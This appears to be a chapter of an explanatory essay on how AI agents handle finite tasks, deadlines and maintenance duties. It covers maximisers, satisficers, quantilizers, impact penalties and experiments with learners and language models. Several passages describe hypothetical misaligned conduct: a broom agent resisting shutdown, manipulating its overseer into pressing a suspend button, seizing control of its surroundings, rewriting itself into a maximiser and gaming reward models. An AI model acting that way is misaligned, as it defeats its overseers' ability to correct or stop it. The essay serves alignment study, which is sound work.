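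It does allow a deadline of a fixed number of steps. A designer could write a chain of rules that passes a label from one step to the next and, at the tenth step, requires the robot to send the message if it hasn't already. The robot could then no longer comply by waiting. But if its radio was broken at the tenth step, it would have no compliant action left, so it would stop and still be weakly compliant.

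## The cauldron: a finite task given to a maximiser

The rover drops a goal once it believes the goal has been achieved, but a maximiser may keep trying to make success more certain, even if its task is finite. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this point in a 2017 talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. The talk uses a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop.

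Soares imagines that Mickey controls the broom with a computer program. The program gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It predicts the expected score of each action it has time to consider, then picks one that scores high. This duty has a clear limit in content because a second full cauldron would earn nothing, whereas a score of one point per bucket would reward overfilling.

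But the expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full, and the broom can nearly always raise that probability a little. Even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, it can fetch more water in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might use up the whole world, so its designers might ask for exactly one million instead. Bostrom replies that the AI could never be certain it had made them, since it might have hallucinated them or have false memories. It would therefore expect a higher score from checking again than from stopping. Bostrom calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. *Superintelligence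 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives a version with only ten paperclips.

The extra work differs in the two examples. Adding water can help to fill the cauldron, but counting paperclips is useful to the AI only because it might reveal a shortage that the AI could then fix.

The second fault Soares finds in the broom's program is that its score leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. Mickey's own score might include −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. Soares argues that maximising the expected score makes even small errors in a scoring function "blow up".

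*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) qualifies this claim with a short proof. Suppose the broom's score for every possible plan is within ε of Mickey's. The broom may overrate the plan it picks by up to ε and underrate the best plan by up to ε, so its choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. If the error never exceeds 0.01, Mickey loses at most 0.02. But the broom's score overrates flooding by about 10, so the proof guarantees Mickey little. Tests might also miss the error if none of the plans they cover causes a flood.

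### How much effort is enough?

Suppose *e* units of effort leave a 10⁻ᵉ chance of failure, so each unit makes failure ten times less likely, as each courier did for the neighbour's groceries. The penalty is 1,000 for failure and 1 for each unit of effort.

| Effort | Chance of failure | Expected penalty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 101 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 12 |
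| 3 | 0.001 | 1 | 4 |
| 3.36 | 0.00043 | 0.43 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 6.001 |

More effort is worthwhile as long as it lowers the sum of the expected penalty and the effort itself, 1,000 × 10⁻ᵉ + *e*. This sum is lowest when 10ᵉ equals 1,000 times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2,303, which makes the best effort about 3.4 units. A maximiser whose effort counts against its score therefore stops at that point.

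How much effort the maximiser makes depends on how much its score deducts for each unit. Each time that deduction becomes ten times smaller, the best amount of effort rises by exactly one unit, so at a deduction of 0.001 it is about 6.4. If nothing is deducted, there is no best amount, because every extra unit still lowers the expected penalty. The broom is in this situation because its score deducts nothing for effort.

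With a threshold, by contrast, an agent that needs only a 99 per cent chance of success can stop at 2 units, whatever the price or the penalty. But the threshold sets only a minimum, so it also allows the agent to use 50.

### Keeping the cauldron full

Now suppose the broom has to keep the cauldron full for 1,000 steps. This is a maintenance obligation, so the broom must succeed at every step. If the chance of failure at each step is *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance of succeeding at all of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

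| Chance of failure per step | Chance of 1,000 steps without failure |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 90% |
| 0.00001 | 99% |

For the same 99 per cent chance of success, the broom now needs a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per step. That takes 5 units of effort at each step and 5,000 in total, compared with 2 units for filling the cauldron once.

Suppose the broom can instead use 100 units at the start to bolt down the cauldron, seal the lid and lock everyone out of the workshop. If this alone reduces the failure rate to one in 100,000, the broom saves 4,900 units. The saving grows the longer the duty lasts, because the broom uses a fixed amount to control its surroundings instead of using units at every step to deal with threats as they arise.

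Penalising effort makes this preference stronger. If the penalty of 1,000 for failure applies only once, at the first failure, the broom would do better to accept it than to protect the cauldron step by step. But locking the workshop carries an effort penalty of 100 and leaves an expected failure penalty of about 10, so a broom that can lock it will do so. If every failure carries its own penalty of 1,000, the broom would spend about 3.4 units at each step, and locking the workshop is the better option for any duty of 27 steps or more.

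Mickey is part of the surroundings too. Being switched off would lower the broom's expected score, so a broom that can predict this has a reason to stop Mickey from doing it. Soares considers rewriting the score so that, once Mickey presses a suspend button, the broom scores 1 for being suspended. The broom then has a reason to get Mickey to press the button if being suspended is easier than filling the cauldron, and to keep him from pressing it if being suspended is harder. In the first case, the broom can bring about its own relief, like the babysitter who invents a fever.

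Soares also considers adjusting the scoring so that the broom expects the same score whether or not Mickey presses the button. The broom then has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to keep it working. It would behave as if the chance of a press were zero, and might accept a software update that deleted the button.

### Full by noon

Suppose Mickey wants the cauldron full at some time before noon, and nothing after noon affects the score. As in the courier example, the deadline ends the extra effort at noon but doesn't limit it before then. The deadline also leaves the broom with no reason to resist being switched off that afternoon.

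A tight deadline may even make the broom more dangerous. If it would miss the deadline by carrying pails, it has a reason to divert a river instead.

Side effects also continue after the deadline. A broom that left a tap running at 11:59 has no reason to turn it off at 12:01, since the flood no longer affects its score. If it enchanted other brooms to help, they will stop at noon only if their instructions include the same deadline. An agent that is indifferent to everything after noon is safer to switch off, but it won't clean up the mess it made.

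A time limit helps more with maintenance. If the cauldron has to stay full for 10 steps instead of 1,000, a failure rate of one in 1,000 per step is enough for a 99 per cent chance of success. That takes a total of about 30 units of effort, so the broom would no longer use 100 units to lock the workshop. An agent with a shorter duty has less to gain from taking control of its surroundings, though it might still do so if that took little effort.

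Developers can also put a time limit into training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes "myopic" training, in which outcomes beyond a short horizon don't affect what the agent learns. This gives the agent less reason to develop long schemes for exploiting its score, but may also make it worse at long-term planning. One remedy is for an overseer to reward steps that look sensible in the longer run. *MONA* (2025) combines short-horizon training with this kind of approval, and the DeepMind report treats it as a notable exception among methods that developers have mostly not tested in frontier systems.

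### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s to mean accepting an option that is good enough rather than looking for the best. A satisficing broom with a threshold of 99 per cent could stop after 2 units of effort.

Stuart Armstrong's post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that satisficing isn't safe. Armstrong's satisficer has a score that rises with the number of paperclips, and a target of 9, which it meets once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. An agent that maximises the score will do at least as well, on average, as one that only satisfices. So if the satisficer can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximiser may be an easy way to reach the target. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably about as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to forbid this change.

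A reader objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no need to change. Another reader answered with the example of Sally, a satisficer whose threshold is 9 paperclips. She goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would have to accept the 9, so she expects 8.5 on average, below her threshold. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10 and expect 9. She can reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser before the toss. But a third reader observed that a satisficer that chose whole strategies rather than single moves would plan to wait for the 10 without rewriting itself.

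The argument shows that the threshold alone won't prevent a satisficer from becoming a maximiser, though not that every satisficer will become one. A broom can reach 99 per cent by carrying pails or by building a second broom that maximises, and both plans are acceptable under a bare threshold. The broom's choice then depends on the order in which it considers them, or on its designer's rule for breaking ties.

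Several readers suggested capping the score instead, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. A cap prevents some absurd gambles. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected value of 10 paperclips, so it passes Armstrong's threshold, but with a cap it is worth almost nothing. However, an agent with a capped score is still a maximiser. The cauldron's score is capped at 1, and the broom keeps raising the probability of reaching it.

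Making the threshold itself a maintenance obligation doesn't help. If the agent must never let its expected score fall below 9, it has a reason to avoid bad news. As noted in the discussion under Armstrong's post, the agent could reach the threshold once and then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no further information could lower its estimate.

Recent work on satisficing mostly uses simple learning agents. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards. The agent values each action by taking its average reward minus a target, then multiplying by the share of past trials in which it took that action. Suppose it has taken action A in 60 per cent of trials, for an average reward of 0.7, and action B in the other 40 per cent, for an average of 0.4. With a target of 0.5, A is worth 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12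 and B is worth 0.4 × −0.1 = −0.04. The agent takes A again, which raises A's value further, so it settles on A.

With a target of 0.9, both actions fall short, and the value of each falls the more often the agent takes it. If the average rewards stay the same, the agent switches between them for ever. The paper likewise finds that exploration doesn't settle when the target is too high, and examines ways to adjust the target from experience. "Good enough" is a limit in content only if the agent can reach it. A satisficing broom might also never stop if its cauldron leaks and its threshold is 99.999 per cent.

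### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a more exact way to optimise less in a paper on "quantilizers", presented at a workshop in 2016. According to MIRI's summary, *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. It ranks them by expected score and picks one at random from the top share, for example the top 10 per cent.

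Suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 ways to fill the cauldron. One of them, diverting a river through the workshop, has the highest chance of filling it but causes £10,000 of damage. The others cause no damage.

| Agent | Chance of diverting the river | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| copies the person | 1 in 1,000 | £10 |
| picks from the top 10% | 1 in 100 | £100 |
| picks from the top 1% | 1 in 10 | £1,000 |
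| maximiser | certain | £10,000 |

Picking from the top 10 per cent makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If side effects are never beneficial, the expected harm from them is therefore at most ten times what it would be from copying the person. Mickey doesn't have to think of rivers in advance, because the bound holds even if nobody knows which action is harmful.

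MIRI also replies to Armstrong that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people hardly ever fill cauldrons by building a maximiser, the quantilizer will hardly ever do so either.

How reassuring the bound is depends on the base distribution. Ten times a small expected harm is acceptable, but ten times a person's chance of starting a war may not be. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, considers actions with hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. A person's habits might include rare actions that do enormous good and others that do enormous harm, which balance out on average. The top 10 per cent might contain the harmful actions and leave out the good ones. If neither the hidden benefits nor the hidden harms are limited, only copying the person exactly gives a guarantee. If the hidden harms are limited, maximising may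 be better than quantilizing.

MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, which is a problem for maintenance duties. If an agent picks from the top 10 per cent at each step, a particular sequence of three actions can be 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. Over 1,000 steps, the factor can be as large as 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This matters most for harm from a combination of steps, such as collecting locks, keys and chains one at a time and then imprisoning Mickey. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming that the damage from each step depends only on that step. A tenfold bound on every step then gives a tenfold bound on the total. The post also shows that a program can compute such a strategy efficiently. But the assumption fails for an agent that gradually takes control of its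 surroundings.

The idea can now be applied to language models. In a common method called best-of-*N*, a model writes *N* answers and a second program, the reward model, picks the one with the highest predicted quality. As *N* grows, the reward model is more likely to pick an answer that it overrates. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proposes a variant that picks at random from the top 1/*M* of answers, which is in effect a quantilizer. With *M* = 20, it picks from the top 5 per cent whether there are 1,000 answers or a million, so a longer search doesn't make the selection more extreme.

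They prove that the performance of this variant doesn't decline as *N* grows. By the reward model's ranking, an answer from the top 5 per cent beats a typical answer about 97.5 per cent of the time, so the agent gives up little apparent quality. But the result is theoretical, and Sriraman and Block say the method may be too conservative in practice. They expect ordinary best-of-*N*, with a well-chosen *N*, to remain the standard.

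A related method draws an answer at random but favours higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on robot models and reports that, without any selection, the robot model completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but favouring higher scores only very slightly lost most of the gain. No setting was best throughout, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

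The Google DeepMind report says satisficers and quantilizers are unlikely to be worth their drawbacks, because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where it would do no harm. *MONA* lists a different shortcoming of quantilizing: it is hard to assess what counts as good enough. For the cauldron, 99 per cent seems good enough, but few people could say what percentile of human effort they want from an agent designing a drug.

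### Charging for effort and for side effects

Another approach is to let the agent maximise but penalise it for what it uses or changes. A commenter on the post *In praise of maximizing with some caveats* points out that searching for a solution takes time, and that a designer can include a penalty for this in the problem. The earlier calculation included such a penalty and gave a best effort of about 3.4 units.

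But effort is a poor measure of harm. Opening a sluice gate takes one pull of a lever, while carrying twenty pails from the well takes all morning. A penalty on effort would make the broom more likely to open the sluice. The broom might also avoid the penalty by building a helper whose work doesn't count as its own.

Impact penalties try to measure the side effects directly. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a well-known version called attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals unrelated to the task. For each action, the agent works out how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal afterwards, and compares this with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

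penalty(*a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)|

Here *Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the best score the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* after action *a*. The agent divides the penalty by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its ordinary score.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are sweeping the floor and fetching books, and the broom could score 10 on each after doing nothing. Carrying a few pails wets the floor slightly and lowers both scores to 9.9, a total penalty of 0.2. Flooding the workshop lowers them to 2 and 0, a total penalty of 18. If the scaling factor is 20 and λ is 1, these penalties become 0.01 and 0.9. Carrying the pails gives a 99 per cent chance of a full cauldron, so it is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Flooding the workshop makes a full cauldron nearly certain but is worth only about 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

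The penalty counts increases as well as decreases. If taking over the castle would let the broom score 25 on each goal, the penalty would be 30, even though the broom could then sweep better than before. This makes the method relevant to long maintenance duties, where the broom gains most from control.

Choosing a baseline for comparison is difficult, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) discusses several. Comparing with the starting state might penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as rain coming through the roof. The paper instead compares each action with doing nothing at that step, so that inaction is never penalised and the agent isn't penalised twice for one effect. But turning on a tap hardly changes what the broom could achieve, because the broom could turn the tap off again. If it then does nothing while the water rises, it receives no penalty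 for that inaction.

Maintenance creates a further problem, because inaction may be the harmful option. The DeepMind report makes this point about fallback plans for AI systems. If a self-driving car is heading for a wall, stopping its computer from acting isn't enough, because somebody still has to steer. Similarly, an agent that keeps a dam from overflowing changes a great deal compared with one that does nothing, so a large impact penalty would discourage it from doing its duty.

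Overman and Bayati list three limitations of the original method. The agent has to compute the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, nobody has a principled way to choose λ, and the method gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, which can be smaller AI models. It also raises λ after each harmful outcome and lowers it after safe ones. This controls the long-run rate of harm, so it suits frequent, tolerable failures but offers much less protection against a disaster that can happen only once.

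Impact penalties have also been hard to use outside simple simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers them limited to settings such as grid worlds, because they need an environment the agent can fully observe. Researchers have since tried simpler penalties on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents ask each other for favours, some of which can harm a team that isn't present. Penalising this harm reduced its rate among the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

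### Do trained agents maximise?

All of these remedies assume an agent that seeks the highest possible score. Critics doubt that trained AI systems work this way. Training adjusts a network towards behaviour that scored well, but the finished network may not compute expected scores. It may have learned to fetch water and stop when the cauldron is full, as a person would.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a related reason for doubt. Following Simon, it argues that real agents have too little information, computing power and time to optimise over all possible futures, so they have to look for a course of action that seems adequate. On this view, today's agents are already satisficers.

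However, an agent may accept a plan because it is good enough, or because the agent can't find a better one. Only the first kind would still accept the same plan if it had a faster computer. Soares's program is the second kind, since it considers only as many actions as it has time for, and it still floods the workshop. Soares also warns that a system with a modest overall task may contain parts that maximise something else, such as the efficient use of memory.

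The type of training probably matters too. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) contrast objectives based on outcomes with objectives based directly on actions, as when an AI learns to imitate people. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any fixed outcome-based objective will cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. This supports limits on effort, but the proof can't show that training produces such agents, because it assumes an agent that picks the best policy for its objective and knows how its environment works.

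Imitation has its own drawback. Marklund and colleagues observe that very capable AI is promising because it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this relies on rewarding outcomes. A broom that only copied people would stop when they stop, but it couldn't fill a cauldron that nobody knew how to fill.

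## Learning agents with deadlines and set points

Experiments can help show whether trained agents overdo a finite task, as the broom does in theory. Researchers have given deadlines and maintenance duties to reinforcement learners in simple games and to language models.

### Rewarding compliance

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way for an authority to impose rules on a learner that already has its own task. The name comes from a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The authority writes its rules in a temporal logic for finite traces, and the learner earns an extra reward when it satisfies them.

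A program turns each rule into an automaton, a simple machine that is in one of a few states and changes state according to what happens at each step. The learner receives the automaton's state along with the state of its world, so it can tell that it left home an hour ago and hasn't yet reached the market, even if its surroundings don't show this.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, calculated how such rewards can lead a learner to prolong its run. Their agent is a merchant who crosses a map, collects wood and ore, and sells them at a market. Bandits attack on some squares. The merchant can fight, hand over the goods or try to escape, but escape attempts always fail.

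If the merchant is forbidden to cut wood, it complies at every step where it cuts none, even when no tree is nearby, and earns a reward *r* each time. In one example, collecting a resource earns 50 points, selling it earns 100, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent. The merchant will leave the tree alone only if *r* exceeds the 50 points for the wood plus the value of selling it six steps later, which is 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 53. So *r* must be more than about 103.

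But the merchant can also stay with the bandits and keep trying to escape. It then collects *r* for 15 steps instead of the 10 that the journey takes, and loses only 50 points at the end. For the journey to be worth more, *r* must be less than 60. No value of *r* meets both conditions, so the merchant either cuts the wood or never gets to the market. There is no time limit to stop the merchant from earning credit for a duty that requires no action. A different discount might remove the problem, but the designers may have already chosen the discount to suit the merchant's main task.

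### Penalties for two kinds of duty

Neufeld and colleagues therefore have each automaton issue a penalty when it detects a violation, so a merchant gains nothing by lingering with the bandits.

The table follows two duties that begin when the merchant is at home: an achievement obligation to visit the market before sundown and a maintenance obligation to keep a lamp lit until sundown. The lamp is an added example.

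| Step | What happens | Visit the market | Keep the lamp lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at home, lamp lit | duty begins | duty begins |
| 1 | on the road, lamp lit | no penalty | no penalty |
| 2 | on the road, lamp out | no penalty | penalty |
| 3 | on the road, lamp out | no penalty | penalty |
| 4 | sundown, lamp lit, still on the road | penalty, duty ends | duty ends |

The two kinds of obligation differ in what the automaton does after a violation. For an achievement obligation, it returns to its starting state and waits for a new trigger, so the duty to visit the market lapses at sundown, like the baker's duty to deliver the cake. A duty that persists after a violation, like the duty to pay an invoice, would need a different automaton. For a maintenance obligation, the automaton returns to the state it was in just before the violation. The duty is still in force, so the merchant has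 a reason to relight the lamp.

Without these resets, an automaton would stay in its final state permanently after detecting one violation. Neufeld and colleagues note that a merchant that had entered one dangerous square would then have no reason to avoid the next, since it would be punished either way.

But the rule for maintenance obligations has a gap. If the lamp is already out when the merchant is at home, the state just before the violation is the starting state, in which no duty is in force. The merchant incurs one penalty, steps onto the road and can walk in the dark without further penalty. The gap hasn't affected the published tests, because their only maintenance duties are standing prohibitions, which need no trigger.

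### The market before sundown

In the test of the market duty, the merchant lost 50 points for missing sundown. After 5,000 practice runs, it took a shorter route that earned less but reached the market in time. When the duty conflicted with the task, the merchant followed the duty, but only because the penalty was larger than the lost profit. The researchers had found a suitable penalty by trial and error. They report the results as drawings of the learned routes, so the test shows that a learner can meet a deadline but not how reliably.

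A year later, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan replaced the trial and error with a calculation in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that make the merchant respect the ranking. In their main test, visiting the market before sundown ranks above avoiding dangerous squares, and every route to the market passes through at least one.

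With only the ban on danger, the merchant circles near its home until time runs out. It fails its task entirely because staying at home is the surest way to comply. When it also has the market duty, the merchant crosses the one dangerous square it can't avoid, then stays away from a second one even though the route through it offers more to collect. Here a positive duty with a deadline ends the passivity that a negative duty had caused.

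The computed penalties are 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous square, so the lower-ranking norm has the larger penalty. This is probably because the merchant already earns money at the market and needs little extra incentive to go there, whereas the penalty for entering a dangerous square has to outweigh the value of the goods on that route. A penalty therefore depends on the agent's other rewards as well as on the duty's importance. If the price of ore doubled, the designer might have to recalculate the penalties.

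Neufeld and colleagues prove that, when the norms don't conflict, an agent that complies as well as possible with each of them minimises the "discounted count" of its violations, in which later violations count for less. At a discount of 10 per cent per step, a violation 20 steps from now counts about an eighth as much as one now. An agent that has to break a rule once will therefore prefer to break it later.

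The calculation is also slow. Finding the two penalties took about two and a half hours on a map of only a few squares.

### A hungry Pac-Man

The 2026 follow-up by Neufeld and colleagues does report rates, using a small version of the arcade game *Pac-Man* with 55 food pellets worth 10 points each and two ghosts. Ghosts normally eat Pac-Man, but for a short time after swallowing a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, while the "hungry" norm requires Pac-Man to eat one before its score reaches 100.

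The table shows per-game averages for two standard learning methods, PPO and DQN. Each row averages the results of 20 separately trained agents, which played 10,000 games each.

| Norms and method | Missed deadlines | Ghosts eaten | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none, PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% | 1,498 |
| vegan, PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| hungry, PPO | 0.06 | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| both, PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
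| both, DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |

Each norm works well on its own. The ban lowers Pac-Man's score a lot, because Pac-Man gives up 200 points per ghost, while the deadline lowers it very little. When both norms apply they conflict, and the researchers rank the deadline higher. The best result is then to eat exactly one ghost per game, and the PPO agents come close to this. They mostly stop once they have met the achievement obligation, so the limit in content holds.

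DQN's agents do much worse, perhaps because they can put off the deadline. They eat a ghost in roughly 9 per cent of games and miss the deadline in about 41 per cent. In the other half or so, they do neither, so their score must have stayed below 100. The deadline is a score that Pac-Man partly controls, so an agent can delay it indefinitely by not collecting pellets. The averages don't show how often this happened, because a ghost may also have caught Pac-Man early. A deadline set as a number of steps would separate the two explanations.

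Delayed penalties also make learning harder. When the agents learned from images of the game instead of a list of its features, training with both norms failed to produce good players. The researchers explain that the penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after Pac-Man should have eaten the ghost, so the agent struggles to connect the two. Maintenance duties have less of this problem because the penalty comes at the step where the agent fails.

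They also criticise the strict ranking used a year earlier. Suppose a self-driving car's highest-ranking norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of one, so the car stays in the garage. The same pursuit of certainty makes the broom keep fetching water, but here it leads to inaction. The 2026 method instead searches for penalties that score well on a weighted sum, in which a large improvement on one norm can outweigh slightly more violations of another. For the vegan norm, it set the penalty at 1,637 points per ghost. Larger penalties brought few further improvements.

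So these learners can respect limits in time and content if a designer builds the limits into the penalties. None of the tests limits effort itself. The merchant and Pac-Man also have very few ways to overdo a duty, because neither can hire a courier or lock up the bandits.

### Holding two levels steady

Language models usually have no automaton that tracks which duties are in force, so they have to work this out from their instructions and the record of what has happened so far. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a set point, a target value like the temperature set on a thermostat. This is a maintenance duty with a limit in content, since both too much and too little count as failure.

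The experiments used two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step the model read some numbers, replied with one or two whole numbers and received a reward.

| Task | What the model had to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| one set point | eat enough potatoes to keep one bodily level near its target | mostly succeeded |
| two set points | do the same for two independent levels | pushed one level far above its target |
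| two harvests | divide up to 10 units per step between two goods, each worth less the more it had | put everything into one good |
| a renewable stock | harvest potatoes without slowing their regrowth too much | GPT-4o mini took too little, Claude 3.5 Haiku too much |

With two set points, the models drifted from balancing to accumulating. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to 100 for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second level at almost every step, although that level was already high enough, and finished 227 units above the target. In another trial, it took 15 units, then 20, then 25, and was taking 325 by the end. The second level finished nearly 11,000 units above its target of 100, while the model kept adjusting the first level sensibly.

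In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial by dividing its 10 units fairly evenly between two goods. By the eleventh step it was putting all 10 into the first good, and it did so for the rest of the trial. The model was right to accumulate, but it should not have neglected the other good. Telling the models that balance was beneficial helped, but some trials still failed.

*BioBlue* doesn't give failure rates, but it prints selected failures and publishes the raw logs, from which readers can calculate the rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta about the same experiments, adds that some trials succeeded to the end and that models that went wrong usually didn't recover.

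The models failed to recover partly because of the task's design. They could raise a level but not lower it, so after overshooting they could only stop eating and wait for random changes to bring the level down. A model that was 200 units too high couldn't have got back to the target in the remaining steps without extraordinary luck, but it could have stopped eating, and often it didn't.

### Maximising or imitating?

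The limit in content was the one that failed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble "runaway optimisers". Their hypotheses include that models fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, and that training combines several aims by adding up their scores. In such a sum, more of one good can always make up for the loss of another, so a model may neglect one aim entirely without lowering its total score.

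A third hypothesis is that the models imitate themselves. A language model predicts how a text continues, and after 30 steps much of the text consists of its own earlier answers. This seems to fit the most dramatic trial better. The supply of potatoes was unlimited, so a model maximising potatoes could have asked for a million at once. Instead, the model continued the series 15, 20, 25, 30. In the task with the renewable stock, GPT-4o mini also got stuck repeating 2, 3, 4 and harvested too little as a result, which maximising doesn't explain.

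Repeating the experiment without the record of earlier steps could help to decide between these explanations. The models didn't strictly need the record, because each new message gave the current levels. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, imitation would be the more likely cause. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say they included the record mainly to expose weaknesses in how models use it, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

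Their results also come from two small models that are now old. The researchers did most of the work in early 2025, and the February 2026 revision still covers only those two. The results therefore don't show whether current models fail in the same way.

Other experiments show that language models can hold a single set point for longer. In *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026), five models used a heater and a fan to control the temperature of a simulated box. The target changed over time, and each trial lasted about 360 one-minute steps. The two largest models, Qwen-3 14B and GPT-4o, tracked the target accurately. The smaller ones often misunderstood what the heater and fan would do.

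The box was easier than the two set points in that the models could correct a mistake, since they could cool it as well as heat it. They also had only one temperature to control, and *BioBlue*'s models also managed when they had a single level to control. But Østensen and colleagues show that a long series of similar steps isn't enough by itself to make a model run away. In some trials they also asked the models, in ordinary language, to use the heater or the fan as little as possible, a limit on effort that *BioBlue* didn't include. Letting the two largest models test their plans on a physical model of the box made their control smoother and saved energy.

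Training can help small models as well. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model that at first applied the temperature-control rules correctly only 39.5 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, and with a system checking its answers, the model brought the temperature to within two degrees of a 25-degree target in 100 steps, whatever the starting temperature. These trials again had one set point, so the obvious next test would be to give a current model two set points.

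### Knowing when the deadline is

A deadline is useful to an agent only if the agent can tell how close the deadline is. The merchant's automaton registers sundown automatically, but a language model learns the time only from the text it receives, unless its software gives it a clock. If a user writes at noon and again at five, the second message may look to the model as if it came straight after the first.

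*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) tests this with timed negotiations. Some agents were told the time limit only at the start, while others were also told at every turn how much time remained. Agents told only at the start did not reliably adapt as time ran out, and the reminders changed how negotiations ended. An agent that loses track of time may hold out for a better price until it is too late to make a deal, even if it otherwise bargains well.

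Models also misjudge how long their own work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave 68 tasks to models from four families. The models overestimated the time they needed by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes, as a person might, for tasks that took them seconds. On tasks with several steps, their estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten.

Overestimating how long work takes isn't the worst mistake for an agent with a deadline, since it encourages an early start. But an agent that has an hour and thinks each check of its work takes ten minutes, when it really takes two, will plan six checks where it could do thirty, or refuse a job it could easily finish. If the error were constant, dividing every estimate by five would correct it. However, the models were also bad at judging which of two tasks would take longer. On pairs where the task that sounded harder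 was quicker, GPT-5 was right only 18 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Garikaparthi concludes that models have learned a great deal from text about how long things take but have no experience of their own speed.

In all these cases the time limit failed because the agent didn't know how close it was to the limit, not because it wanted to continue. *AgentTime* (2026), which studies whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, describes evidence that giving them a clock may not be enough to fix this. In a test called TicToc, agents have to decide whether their information is too old to rely on, and they keep making mistakes even when the messages have timestamps. The reminders in the negotiations may have worked better because they stated the remaining time directly, whereas an agent given a timestamp has to notice it, subtract,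 and then work out why the answer matters.

*AgentTime* also describes a project, Timely Machine, that rewards models for using the whole of a time budget. This would suit a user who wants the best answer available in 30 seconds. It would be a mistake for most duties with a deadline, because it turns a limit into a target. Someone who has to return a library book by Friday doesn't fulfil that duty any better by waiting until closing time.

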